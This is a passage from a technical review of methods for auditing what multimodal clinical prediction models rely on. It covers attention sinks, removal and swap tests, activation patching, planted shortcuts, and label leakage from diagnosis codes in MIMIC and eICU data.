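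Like the models of Wang and colleagues, LLaVA is a language model that takes embeddings of other kinds of data in its token sequence, though it is not a clinical model. If the clinical models work similarly, a prediction marker collects most of its information about diagnoses and laboratory results in the middle layers, and the final layer is one of the least informative to examine.

Averaging attention over heads can also hide changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared successful and failed attempts by language models to follow an instruction not to use a particular word. It found that, when the pressure to use the word was high, average attention was nearly the same in both cases. Attention to the forbidden word was 0.012 in successes and 0.011 in failures, and attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both. The contrastive model's unchanged heat maps are therefore weak evidence that its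 reasoning did not change.

### Attention sinks

Some tokens, called attention sinks, receive a lot of weight for reasons that have little to do with their content. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the usual explanation in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies. Softmax makes a head distribute all of its weight even when no token is relevant, so the head learns to put the surplus somewhere harmless. In LLaMA and other common language models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads.

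The first token in a causal model is a natural attention sink, regardless of its meaning. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that every later token can attend to it, but it can attend only to itself, so attention never brings it new information. In a chatbot, the first token is usually a special start marker. In the eICU timelines, Wang and colleagues placed demographics at minute zero along with the acute physiology scores, so demographics was the first clinical token or close to it, though a start marker may have preceded it.

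They describe the non-contrastive model as defaulting to demographics as an "attention sink", and then conclude that demographic risk was driving its prediction. In the technical literature, the term implies nearly the opposite. Su and colleagues write that the essential property of a sink is that it receives a lot of attention but contributes little. If demographics was a sink in this sense, the vertical band is a poor reason to think that the model was judging the patient by age or ethnicity. One way to check would be to put a meaningless token first. If the band moved to the new token, it was there because of position.

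A sink can still affect the output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) works through the case in which the sink's value vector is close to zero:

output ≈ (1 − s₀) × (average of the other value vectors, using their renormalised weights)

Suppose the sink's weight, s₀, is 0.8 and a laboratory result with a value of 5 has the remaining 0.2. The output is 1. If s₀ falls to 0.6, the laboratory result's weight rises to 0.4 and the output doubles to 2, although the sink contributes nothing in either case. This suggests another reading of the eICU case, in which a mostly idle head began to use the laboratory result once the diagnoses were removed. That would be a real change in the computation and would support part of what Wang and colleagues concluded, but it would not mean that the model depended less on demographics.

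Sinks may carry content, although their definition suggests otherwise. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) finds that their value vectors have a distinct direction and are not simply close to zero. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that sinks add much the same vector to every token's output. *Contribution Weights* (2026) proposes that this vector cancels the drift that builds up from many small weights on irrelevant tokens. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that sinks carry information about the whole input and that this information shapes what the model writes.

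This disagreement matters for a clinical model because the attention weight on the token is the same whether or not the token's vector varies with a patient's ethnicity. A vector that varied in this way would be the influence that Wang and colleagues feared, while one that is the same for every patient is harmless.

Sinks also make changed predictions harder to interpret. Fan, Zhao and colleagues blocked all attention from text to image tokens in the first two layers of LLaVA, and accuracy on GQA fell from 61.95 to 57.41. When they instead sent all of that attention to a single image token chosen at random, accuracy returned to 61.98. Accuracy therefore depended on having an image token to receive the attention in those layers, and almost any image token would work, so the original drop did not show that the model relied on the image's content there.

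The first radiology note may have been an attention sink, since it had high attention throughout the stay, as a sink does in a heat map. Deleting it may have made the prediction wrong because the model lost the note's findings, or because it lost a sink. Replacing the note with an uninformative token in the same position would help to distinguish these explanations.

Attention sinks vary in strength between heads. *Surgery* (2026) found a strong sink in the first head of layer 32, the last layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and a weak one in the first head of layer 1. Wang and colleagues plotted the last layer of a closely related model, so that layer may well have contained strong sinks, although their fine-tuning on patient events could have changed this.

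### The debate over attention as explanation

Researchers were debating whether attention explains a model's predictions long before anyone built clinical models on large language models. Much of the early evidence comes from recurrent networks with a single attention layer.

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, trained such networks on intensive care notes to predict readmission, death within a year and 25 phenotypes. They also predicted complications, using records from 7,174 patients who had hip or knee surgery. Attention raised the recurrent networks' AUROC by 0.08 to 0.13. They then compared the attention weights with gradient-based measures of each word's importance, using Kendall's τ, a correlation between two rankings that is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For the recurrent networks,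 τ averaged between 0.24 and 0.49, depending on the task and the outcome.

The correlation was between 0.55 and 0.89 for a much simpler model that processed each word separately before applying attention. This is probably because each attention weight in that model applies to a single word, while a recurrent network mixes in information from the surrounding words. Deep transformers also mix information across tokens, so they are closer to recurrent networks in this respect.

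The study also changed the weights directly, either by shuffling them at random or by searching for weights as different as possible from the originals that gave nearly the same output. In most cases the prediction hardly changed. In one example the output went from 0.694 to 0.699 although the attention had moved to different words. The study concluded that "treating attention weights as 'explanations' for predictions is unwarranted".

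Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to an earlier paper by Jain and Wallace that had used the same methods. They objected that the alternative weights did not come from any model. A trained network computes its weights with components trained together with the rest of the network, and replacing the weights by hand for one patient at a time breaks that link. They also argued that an explanation need not be the only possible one. Several sets of weights may lead to the same prediction, but the model did use one of them, so those weights can be *an* explanation.

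They backed this up with experiments, including two tasks based on intensive care discharge summaries. When they forced a network to weight every word equally, its F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as the best) fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for detecting diabetes. The score hardly fell for sorting news articles, which the network could do almost as well without attention, so that task could not settle the debate.

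Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the recurrent network's attention weights to a simple model that saw each word in isolation. For diabetes, this model scored 0.404 with equal weights and 0.753 with the network's weights, so the network had evidently learned something about which words matter. They also trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with different attention. With weights from one of these, the simple model scored only 0.503 for diabetes. In the second clinical task, telling acute from chronic anaemia, the imitation's weights worked as well as the original weights.

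The results from the imitating models matter most for an audit. For diabetes, one of these models matched the original's F1 score and its predictions differed from the original's by only 0.015 on average, but its attention was substantially different. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should "provide pause" to anyone looking for one true account of how a model links inputs to outputs.

Their first objection does not apply to removal tests, because the same trained model computes the weights in both runs. The shift that Wang and colleagues saw is therefore the model's own response to the deletion. But their reply does not make that shift evidence of reliance. It also raises the question of whether Wang and colleagues' models predict any worse with equal attention weights in the final layer, which they could have tested easily. If the models do not, the pattern of weights in that layer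 hardly matters to their predictions.

### Newer tests on clinical models

In a March 2026 benchmark, Fan, Wu and colleagues compared six explanation methods on MIMIC-IV models. One, developed by Chefer, Gur and Wolf, multiplies the attention weights by the gradient of the prediction with respect to those weights, then combines the results. A large weight therefore counts for little if changing it would hardly affect the prediction. Another, integrated gradients, which does not use attention, gradually changes the input from an uninformative baseline to the patient's real values and adds up the gradients along the way.

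The benchmark scored each method on about 1,000 randomly selected samples per task. A method scored higher the more the predicted probability fell after removing the features it marked as important, and the less it changed after removing those it marked as irrelevant. Gradient-weighted attention works only on models with attention, so it was tested on six pairs of model and task. It beat integrated gradients in four of them, each of the other methods in at least five, and a random ranking in all six. It was also about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. The one reported exception to its good performance was a transformer that predicted length of stay with less than half the accuracy of the other models.

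This is good evidence that attention contains useful information about clinical predictions, although four wins out of six is a narrow lead. It does not support the heat maps of Wang and colleagues, because the benchmark did not test attention weights without gradients.

GIM, a method Edin and colleagues designed to correct for attention self-repair, did worse than the random ranking in two of nine pairs. Fan, Wu and colleagues suggest that GIM's benefits may appear only in much larger transformers.

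Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, tested attention weights without gradients in a model that forecasts a patient's next measurements. Using intensive care data with 37 variables, they masked the three most attended variables by setting their weights to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one, and measured the change in mean squared error. The error rose by 0.0417 from a baseline of about 0.002, whereas masking the three least attended variables lowered it by about 0.00001. The effect differed widely between variables. After the top three were masked, the error was about 130 times as large for oxygen saturation but 43% higher for ALT, a liver enzyme.

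Joshi and Hauskrecht conclude that the weights are faithful. This is plausible for their model because its design avoids several of the problems above. The model applies attention directly to the latest values and trends of named variables, without dozens of earlier layers to mix them, so the weight on lactate reflects attention to lactate itself.

The test is easier to pass than it looks, though, because variables with almost no weight contribute almost nothing to a weighted sum, so masking them was never likely to matter. Masking the top three variables also removes information and increases the weights of the others at the same time. In one of the paper's creatinine forecasts, the top three held 0.91 of the weight. Removing them would multiply every other weight by about 11, and this increase may cause some of the extra error. A stricter comparison would have masked three variables chosen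 at random, or replaced the contents of the top three without changing their weights.

Heat maps might still be worth showing if clinicians found them helpful. Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, asked five medical experts to classify 200 research articles each by study design, with a transformer's help. The software highlighted words according to final-layer attention averaged over heads, as in the heat maps of Wang and colleagues. The experts' average ratings of the highlighting were at most about 3 out of 5, while they rated the model's predicted probability above 4. Five people are too few to settle whether heat maps help, and a display can be useful without being faithful to the model, but the result gives little reason to prefer this kind of display.

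### Using a shift to choose the next test

A shift in attention can help an auditor decide what to test next. There may be hundreds of tokens to investigate for each patient, and collecting a transformer's attention weights takes almost no extra compute. A large excess of attention on one token, in the same heads and across many stays, is a good reason to examine that token first.

In the eICU case, a reasonable hypothesis is that the model's prediction depends on the second laboratory token when the diagnoses are removed. This could easily be false, since the token may have gained attention weight only because the weights were renormalised, or its value vector may hardly affect the output. The fall in attention to demographics suggests a second hypothesis, that the diagnoses affected how strongly the model attended to demographics in the original run.

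Tokens that show no excess attention should stay on the list of inputs to test. An input can influence a prediction through the middle layers without showing up in the last layer's attention, and a token whose weight stays the same can still contribute something different if its value vector has changed. An auditor who has a medical or ethical reason to worry about an input, such as a patient's ethnicity or insurance, should test it whatever the heat map looks like.

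## Tests that change the suspected input itself

Deleting the diagnoses from the eICU stay left the suspected substitute, the second laboratory token, unchanged. To find out whether the model depends on that token, an auditor has to change it by deleting it together with the diagnoses, blocking the model's access to it, or replacing it with another patient's result.

### Removing two inputs together

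Joint removal takes four runs of the same model on the same record: with both inputs, without input A (the target), without input B (the suspected substitute), and with neither. Let f be the log-odds of the outcome that the model originally predicted. Then f(both) − f(without B) is the effect of B while A is present, and f(without A) − f(neither) is its effect once A is gone. The interaction term is the first effect minus the second:

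interaction = f(both) − f(without A) − f(without B) + f(neither)

If both inputs support the prediction, a negative interaction means that B matters more once A is gone, as it would if B could substitute for A. A positive interaction means that B matters more while A is present, for example when a test result is worrying only in patients with a certain diagnosis. An interaction of zero means that the effect of B does not depend on A.

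The table applies this to four made-up models, including the either-or model described earlier. The patient has both a serious diagnosis (D = 1) and an abnormal laboratory result (L = 1).

| Logit of death | Effect of L with D present | Effect of L with D removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 + 4L | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| −2 + 2D + 2L | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| −2 + 4 × max(D, L) | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| −2 + 4 × D × L | 4 | 0 | +4 |

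Wang and colleagues had a similar question. If the model's reliance on the laboratory token was new, the token should have a small effect when the diagnoses are included and a large effect when they are removed.

The measured interaction between two inputs depends on the scale. Suppose the logit is −4 + 2D + 2L, so the effects of the two inputs add up. The risks are 0.50 with both inputs, 0.12 with either one alone and 0.02 with neither. The interaction calculated from these probabilities is about 0.28, so the effect of each input seems to depend on the other, but the interaction is zero on the logit scale.

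Joint removal takes few runs. Testing one target against ten suspects takes 22: the full record, the record without the target, and two more for each suspect. The method's main weakness is that a third input may be able to replace both the target and the suspect, in which case f(neither) will not fall either. Removing more of the record also makes it less like the training data.

In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) used a similar design on MedGemma-27B, a medical model that answers questions about an image and accompanying text. They asked it 14 yes-or-no questions about each of 3,199 chest X-rays, then asked again with the X-ray replaced by one from another study, usually of the same patient. Changing the image changed 4.26% of the answers when the prompt included the radiologist's report and 20.94% when it didn't. Testing only with the report present would therefore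 have badly underestimated how much the model could use the image.

The pattern did not hold for support devices such as tubes and wires. Changing the image changed 11.03% of answers when the model had the report but only 1.44% when it did not, because the model almost always answered yes without the report.

Counting changed answers also missed many shifts in the log-odds. In a version of the test with the report present, 4.7% of the answers changed, but the log-odds moved by more than 0.5 in 32.2% of trials.

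### Shapley values over modalities

With more than two modalities, the effect of an input can differ for every combination of the others. A Shapley value, which comes from game theory, averages these effects. Imagine adding the modalities to an empty record one at a time, in every possible order. The Shapley value of modality i is the average change in the prediction when i joins:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

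Here n is the number of modalities, S is any set that leaves out i, |S| is its size, and f(S) is the prediction from only the modalities in S. An exact calculation needs a run for every subset, which is 4 runs for two modalities and 64 for the six in eICU. A single run gives the predictions at all the markers, so the whole trajectory needs no more runs than one prediction.

For two inputs, the Shapley value is the average of the two effects in the table. For L, that gives 4, 2, 2 and 2. This improves on single removal for the either-or model, whose inputs got no credit under that test. But the last three models get the same value, although one adds its inputs, one needs at least one of them and one needs both. An auditor looking for substitutes therefore needs to measure the interaction as well.

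Shapley values are also subject to the problems of whatever removal method the auditor uses. The average includes runs in which most of the record is missing, and the model's output may be least meaningful in those runs.

### A model with separate routes

Developers can make such tests easier by building a model whose parts they can switch off. *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction* describes one that combines structured measurements, clinical notes and chest X-rays from MIMIC-IV. Three of its ten routes carry one modality each, six carry one modality interpreted using another, and one combines all three. Notes interpreted using an X-ray and an X-ray interpreted using notes are separate routes.

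For each patient and outcome, the model adds up the routes:

decision = Σ over routes of (routing coefficient × activation × content)

The activation measures how strongly the route is expressed for this patient, and the routing coefficient measures how much the route counts towards this outcome. To remove the notes, the auditor switches off the six routes that involve them and rescales the coefficients of the other four so that they again sum to one, without retraining the model.

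| Inputs | AUROC for death in intensive care |
|---|---|
| Structured data, notes and X-rays | 0.80 |
| Structured data and notes | 0.74 |
| Structured data and X-rays | 0.70 |
| Structured data only | 0.76 |

With AUROC in place of a single patient's log-odds, the interaction between notes and X-rays is 0.80 − 0.70 − 0.74 + 0.76 = +0.12. The masking itself probably lowered some of these scores, so they may not show that the notes and X-rays were useful only together. The model did better with structured data alone than with structured data plus either notes or X-rays, and it is hard to see why real X-rays would make a prediction worse. The model had trained only on complete records, and removing either modality switched off the three-way route, to which it gave the most weight.

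When the auditor masks one type of input, the coefficients of the remaining routes rise automatically, as attention weights do. A shift towards structured data is therefore informative only if it is larger than this automatic rise.

### Blocking attention and patching activations

An auditor with access to the model's internals can leave the record intact and intervene on a single token, for example by blocking attention to it. The auditor sets the token's attention weight to zero in chosen layers, so later tokens cannot draw on it directly there. The effect is f(original) − f(blocked), and each choice of layers takes one run.

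The choice of layers matters because blocking attention to a laboratory result has little effect once other tokens carry its information. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues blocked attention to the report from a chosen layer onwards in MedGemma-27B, which has 62 layers. When the block started in the early layers, the model's answers became almost as sensitive to the image as they were without a report. When it started at layer 32 or later, it made no difference. They point out that this shows when the model needs direct access to the report's tokens, and that the model may still use the report's information after that. A block from layer 22 made the answers even more sensitive to the image than leaving out the report did, so blocking is not always equivalent to removal.

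Blocking a token also raises the weights on all the others. Activation patching avoids this by changing what the token contains. The auditor runs the model on a second patient's record, saves the internal vectors at the suspected token, and inserts them at the same point in the first patient's run. McGrath and colleagues did this with whole attention layers in their study of compensation. A common way to express the result is

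share carried = (f(patched) − f(patient)) / (f(donor) − f(patient))

If the patient's logit is 2, the donor's is −2 and the patched run gives 1, the token accounts for (1 − 2) / (−2 − 2) = 0.25 of the difference between the two patients' logits. This fraction is useful only when the two predictions are far apart, and it can fall outside 0 to 1 when other parts of the network respond to the patch. Patching one token separately in each layer of a 32-layer model takes 32 runs, plus one for the donor.

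A related intervention tests the attention shift directly by deleting the diagnoses but holding the attention weights at their defaults, the values they would have had if the scores had not changed. If the prediction is the same as in the ordinary deletion run, the extra attention on the laboratory token did not affect it. This test takes one run, and Wang and colleagues already had everything they needed to do it.

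### Swapping in another patient's data

Swap tests don't require access to the model's internals. They also avoid empty or impossible inputs because the replacement is real data, though its combination with the other inputs may be unusual.

An early version comes from research on language. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, studied tasks with paired inputs, such as deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies or contradicts another (the hypothesis). In some datasets, the hypothesis alone gives away the answer more often than chance. To check whether a model was ignoring the premise, they replaced it with a random one from the same dataset. Two unrelated sentences should be "neutral", so they took every case in which the model had given another answer and measured

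attentiveness = changed answers / original answers that were not neutral

They used five random replacements per case and checked by hand whether the correct answer changed. It did in 92% to 100% of the pairs they examined, depending on the dataset.

Models did not always use a shortcut in their training data. GPT-3 became less attentive when the prompt included more worked examples, even though its accuracy improved.

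The method does not transfer directly to clinical prediction, which has no neutral answer for mismatched inputs. If an auditor combines one patient's diagnoses with another patient's blood tests, nobody knows what the model should predict. Clinical swap tests therefore choose the replacement by its label.

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, call their version Selective Modality Shifting. They gave six models an image and a text, then replaced one of the two with its counterpart from a patient with the opposite diagnosis. The data were 10,000 chest X-rays with reports and 2,000 eye scans with clinical notes. They measured the negative flip rate:

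NFR = (cases right before the swap and wrong after it) / N

They describe this as a fraction of the correct predictions, but N in the formula appears to count all cases. If so, a model that was right 60% of the time could not score above 0.60, and different models' rates are not directly comparable.

Swapping the text caused far more errors than swapping the image, and for two models the flip rate was above 0.60. This is good evidence that the text had a large influence, but weaker evidence that the influence was excessive, because a report from a patient with the opposite diagnosis will often state that diagnosis, and the test counts a prediction that follows the report as an error. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) applies the same procedure and also compares the results with predictions from the image or the text alone.

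Both studies swap in only the opposite label. If the answer changes, the model may be following the label, or it may be unstable and change its answer whenever the image or text changes. A second swap that keeps the label the same can distinguish between these explanations.

### The chest radiograph audit

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, used both swaps. They tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs from 1,608 patients. Five systems receive an image and a question, two language models receive only the question, and one image classifier receives only the radiograph. They ran the swaps on the 1,852 questions about whether a particular finding, such as pneumonia, was present.

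For each question, they replaced the radiograph with one from another patient who had the same label for that finding, and then with one from a patient who had the opposite label. The question stayed the same. They took the answers that a system had originally got right and calculated two rates:

- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share that stayed the same after the same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share that changed after the opposite-label swap.

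The swap specificity premium (SSP) combines them:

SSP = OFR − (1 − UAR)

The part in brackets is the share of answers that changed even though the label had not, so the premium is how much more often answers change when the label changes than when it does not. For Qwen3-VL-32B, it was 48.4 − (100 − 74.3) = 22.7 percentage points. A system that always answers yes has a UAR of 100 and an OFR of 0, and one that answers at random, with yes and no equally likely, has 50 for both, so each gets a premium of zero.

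| System | UAR (%) | OFR (%) | SSP (points) | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 | Uses the image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 | Uses the image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 | Uses the image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 | Uses the image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores the image |
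| MedGemma-27B, text only | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores the image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, text only | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Ignores the image |

The researchers classified a system as using the image if the 95% interval for its premium was entirely above zero, as ignoring the image if neither swap changed any correct answer, and as unstable otherwise. They fixed this rule before running the opposite-label swap. They got the same categories on 1,380 questions from another hospital's radiographs.

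Mistral changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the label changed and 13.6% when the label stayed the same. The same-label swap is necessary because the first figure alone would suggest that the model made modest use of the image.

LLaVA-Med received the image and answered yes to every question. Accuracy alone can hide this kind of failure. On 452 questions in which every finding was present, the text-only MedGemma scored 91.8% without the radiographs because it answered yes to most questions.

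When each radiograph was swapped for one with the opposite label, the systems that used the image kept roughly half of their previously correct answers, which were now wrong. The image classifier, whose only input was the image, also kept about 40% of its answers. Many of the systems' unchanged answers therefore probably came from misreading the new radiograph rather than from not using it.

A positive premium does not show that a system used the finding either. The swapped radiographs matched only on the label, so they could differ in view, other findings or visible medical devices. When the comparison was limited to radiographs taken from the same view, the four systems that used the images still had premiums of 16.1 to 33.5 points.

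To test whether it mattered which part of the image was covered, the researchers blacked out the region that radiologists had marked as showing the finding and, separately, a region of the same size elsewhere. Among the three models that used the image and also read the question, covering the marked region changed 17.5% to 33.5% of correct answers, which was 4.0 to 19.8 percentage points more than covering a region in a comparable position. In a similar test of two radiologists on 100 cases, covering the marked region changed 38.4% of one's correct answers and 13.3% of the other's. An expert can often give the same answer without the main evidence, so an unchanged answer is not by itself a sign of a shortcut.

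The swaps needed a few thousand extra runs per system and a label for every image. They would also work on a commercial model whose internals are secret.

### Removal and the default answer

Lotfinia and colleagues also removed the image or replaced it with random noise or a photograph of a cat. The results depended heavily on what each system answered without a radiograph.

The three models that used both the image and the question either answered "no" or gave no answer when shown noise or the cat. They kept between 25.1% and 41.3% of their correct answers, all on questions where "no" was correct. With no image, Gemma refused to answer, while Qwen answered "yes" 30.5% of the time and kept 64.3% of its correct answers. Qwen therefore needed the image for about 36% of its correct answers by the no-image test, but for at least 59% by the noise test. Mistral kept 86% or 87% of its correct answers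 under all three conditions, mostly because it nearly always answered "no" regardless of the image.

These numbers depend on a system's default answer and the mix of questions, as well as on how the system uses the image. A test set with more questions about absent findings would have made the same systems look less dependent on the radiograph.

The same problem could affect the eICU case. Most intensive care patients survive, so a model that predicts survival whenever it lacks evidence would usually be right. If the task was predicting death and this patient survived, the model's prediction could have stayed correct after the diagnoses were deleted, even if the model used no other evidence in their place. Wang and colleagues could check this by deleting all the clinical events and seeing what the model predicts.

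### Tests with a planted shortcut

In most of these studies, nobody knew in advance what the models relied on, so nobody could check whether a test had reached the right conclusion. The two text-only systems in the radiograph audit certainly ignored the image, but the audit reused their original answers, so their flip rate was zero by design. The routing study did not plant a shortcut. Its model's F1 score for acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke, fell from 0.61 to 0.12 without notes and only to 0.60 without X-rays. The paper suggests that the model may have relied on a noisy or shortcut signal in the notes. But a chest X-ray does not show a stroke, and a note may well describe its symptoms, so the drop without notes could also reflect sensible use of them.

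Researchers can settle such questions by planting a shortcut themselves. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, did this to test a method they call Counterfactual Modality Attribution. It works as follows:

1. Search for small, realistic edits to an image and its text that together change the model's prediction. Generative models propose the edits, and the audited model's own scores guide the search.
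2. Run the model on all four combinations of original and edited image and text.
3. Calculate the effects of the image, the text and their interaction.
4. Compare these three numbers with those for a reference group, and flag unusual cases for a person to inspect along with the edits.

The third step uses the log-odds of the original prediction:

image = f(original image, edited text) − f(both edited)

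text = f(edited image, original text) − f(both edited)

The interaction is calculated as in joint removal, but with edits instead of removals. The three numbers add up to the difference between the original and the edited prediction. The method also reports the size of each number as a percentage of the sum of their absolute values, which hides their signs. For the either-or model, the numbers would be 4, 4 and −4, but each would be reported as a third of the total, so the percentages would not show that the inputs were substitutes.

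One experiment trained two classifiers on pictures of coloured digits paired with text records. The first had to predict the digit in the picture and the second a number in the text, so the correct modality for each was known. The method identified it for all 100 inputs tested on each classifier, as did InterSHAP, an earlier method that also separates interactions from the effects of single modalities. MM-SHAP, which adds up Shapley values for individual words and image patches, gave the image as the answer for only 28% of inputs to the picture classifier. Methods based on Shapley values can therefore be wrong, because the result depends on how a method divides up the input and what it substitutes for the missing parts.

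The planted shortcuts were a small marker in the corner of some digit pictures, a "Site:" line in some text records, and a hospital label burned into some chest X-rays from OpenI, a public collection. The digit shortcuts each appeared in 2% of inputs, and the hospital label appeared in 6% of studies, all of them abnormal. When Hasić and colleagues gave the trained models contradictory evidence, the models still followed the shortcut 77% to 97% of the time. The researchers kept only those cases for the test.

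The method separated shortcut cases from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.987 on the digits and 1.000 on the X-rays. With a threshold meant to flag the most unusual tenth of cases, it caught all the image shortcuts and 73.8% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. These results are strong, but the groups were tiny, with at most 15 digit inputs or 10 X-rays each. InterSHAP detected shortcuts about as well, with AUROCs of 0.985 and 1.000. The new method's main advantage was that it showed where the shortcut was. Its edits overlapped closely with the planted marks, while InterSHAP does not locate anything within a modality.

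A more serious limitation is that the method works by finding unusual cases. The planted shortcuts were rare, so cases that depended on them stood out. If a clinical model used insurance as a shortcut for most patients, those cases would not stand out, and the method might flag nothing. The method is also slow, taking 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor.

### Runs for the eICU case

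The following runs would show whether the prediction for the eICU stay depends on the second laboratory token. Each uses the non-contrastive model that Wang and colleagues have already trained. The auditor would record the logit at every prediction marker, matched by time.

| Run | Change to the record or model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Original prediction |
| 2 | Delete the diagnoses | Repeats the published test |
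| 3 | Delete the second laboratory token | Shows whether the original prediction needed it |
| 4 | Delete both | Shows whether the prediction needs the token once the diagnoses are gone |
| 5 | Delete the diagnoses and a different laboratory token, for ten tokens in turn | Shows what losing any laboratory token does |
| 6 | Delete the diagnoses and swap in the same laboratory test from other patients | Shows whether the prediction follows the result |
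| 7 | Delete the diagnoses and hold attention weights at their defaults | Shows whether the attention shift matters |
| 8 | Delete all clinical events | Shows the default prediction |

Suppose the log-odds of the predicted outcome were 3.0 in run 1, 2.9 in runs 2 and 3, and 0.5 in run 4. The laboratory token would have an effect of 0.1 with the diagnoses in place and 2.4 without them, for an interaction of −2.3. If the predictions in run 5 stayed near 2.9, the auditor could conclude that the model depended on this particular token once the diagnoses were gone. If run 4 gave 2.8 instead, the token would have little effect even without the diagnoses, no matter how strongly the heat map highlighted it. The auditor should then test the acute physiology scores, the treatments and any later repeats of the same blood test, both individually and by deleting them as a group.

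For run 6, the auditor should choose some donor patients whose results are similar to the original patient's and some whose results are clearly different, and should also record the donors' outcomes. Radiographs with opposite labels for a finding should differ in that finding, but choosing donors by outcome alone is not enough here because a patient who died and one who survived can easily have the same sodium level. If the prediction changes only for the different results, the model is using the value. If no donor's result changes the prediction but deleting the token does, the model may be responding to the fact that someone ordered the test, or to the token's place in the sequence.

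With 20 donors, one stay takes 36 runs. Repeating this for 200 stays would take 7,200 runs, enough to show whether the pattern is common. Only run 7 requires access to the model's internals.

Wang and colleagues could also check whether these tests work on a model like theirs by creating a substitute themselves. They could add a made-up laboratory code to the training records of patients with one particular diagnosis, train a new copy of the model, and delete that diagnosis from test patients who have the code. Runs 1 to 5 should then identify the code as the substitute. This check would take much more computation than the other tests because it requires training another model, but the researchers would already know the right answer.

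## Unwanted dependencies found in clinical models

If the proposed runs showed that the eICU prediction depends on the second laboratory token, the auditor would still have to decide whether that dependence is a fault. In other clinical models, researchers have found dependencies ranging from inputs that record the outcome itself to evidence that any doctor would use, with many in between.

### Diagnosis codes

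Coders assign the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) diagnosis codes in MIMIC-IV after the hospital stay. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies after a cardiac arrest. On the first day, the staff know only about the pain, but a model that receives the final list of codes also has the code for the cardiac arrest.

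Researchers used 422,534 MIMIC-IV admissions to test how well diagnosis codes alone predict death in hospital. They trained three standard models on the codes from the same admission, with no vital signs, laboratory results or drugs. On held-out admissions, the models' AUROCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used much of the rest of the record.

The most influential codes in one model included cardiac arrest, which multiplied the odds of death by about 220, brain death (about 113) and palliative care (about 98). The other two models both had palliative care and do-not-resuscitate status among their four most important codes. More surprisingly, a code for superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th in one of those two models. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians tend to document such minor problems when a patient is stable, so the code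 may indicate a low risk.

Some codes are not leaks because they record conditions that doctors know about from the start, such as diabetes or a broken leg. The study did not retrain the models without the codes that leak the most, so it is unclear how much of the 0.97 comes from hindsight.

Ramadan and colleagues reviewed 100 frequently cited prediction studies that used MIMIC data. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 used ICD codes as inputs, although the MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV documentation warns against this. The review did not measure how much the codes had inflated each study's results.

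Some hospitals flag which conditions were present on admission, but coders add the flag after assigning the codes, so it does not solve the problem. The eICU diagnoses have time stamps, so hindsight probably affected the model in the puzzling case much less than it would affect one trained on billing codes.

Notes can leak the outcome too. *From Sentiment to Signal* points out that references to comfort care or family meetings result from a decision doctors have already made, so a model that detects them has not predicted the death. The paper recommends repeating each analysis without the last 24 hours of notes, and again without the last 48, but acknowledges that this also discards a clinically important period.

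Both kinds of leak are possible in the ICU discharge model described earlier. *Operation-aware Multimodal Clinical Decision Support System for ICU Discharge Risk Assessment* predicts whether a patient will return to intensive care within 30 days, using 20,000 stays from MIMIC-III. Its inputs include diagnosis codes, billing codes and discharge summaries.

When the researchers removed the codes, predicted risk changed by 0.057. This does not mean that real risk changed by 5.7 percentage points, because training gave returning patients about nine times the weight of the others, which raised the average predicted risk to 0.404 although only about 10% of patients returned. The model may also have used the codes without needing them. When the researchers retrained a version without notes, leaving out the codes lowered its AUROC only from 0.8251 to 0.8243, much less than the variation between training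 runs.

The timing of the codes is a bigger concern, and the paper does not report when they became available. Some of these patients returned to intensive care during the same hospital admission, so coders would have finalised their codes after the return. Those codes could include the complication that sent the patient back. The study also counts patients who died in hospital as not having returned, so a code for brain death could lower the predicted risk.

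### Orders, timing and missing results

As with the ECGs described earlier, a model can learn from the fact that a laboratory test was ordered as well as from its result. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, call data that reflect a clinician's decision "clinician-initiated". The term covers a non-routine order for troponin, a blood test for heart damage, but not the troponin level, because only the order shows that a doctor suspected a heart attack.

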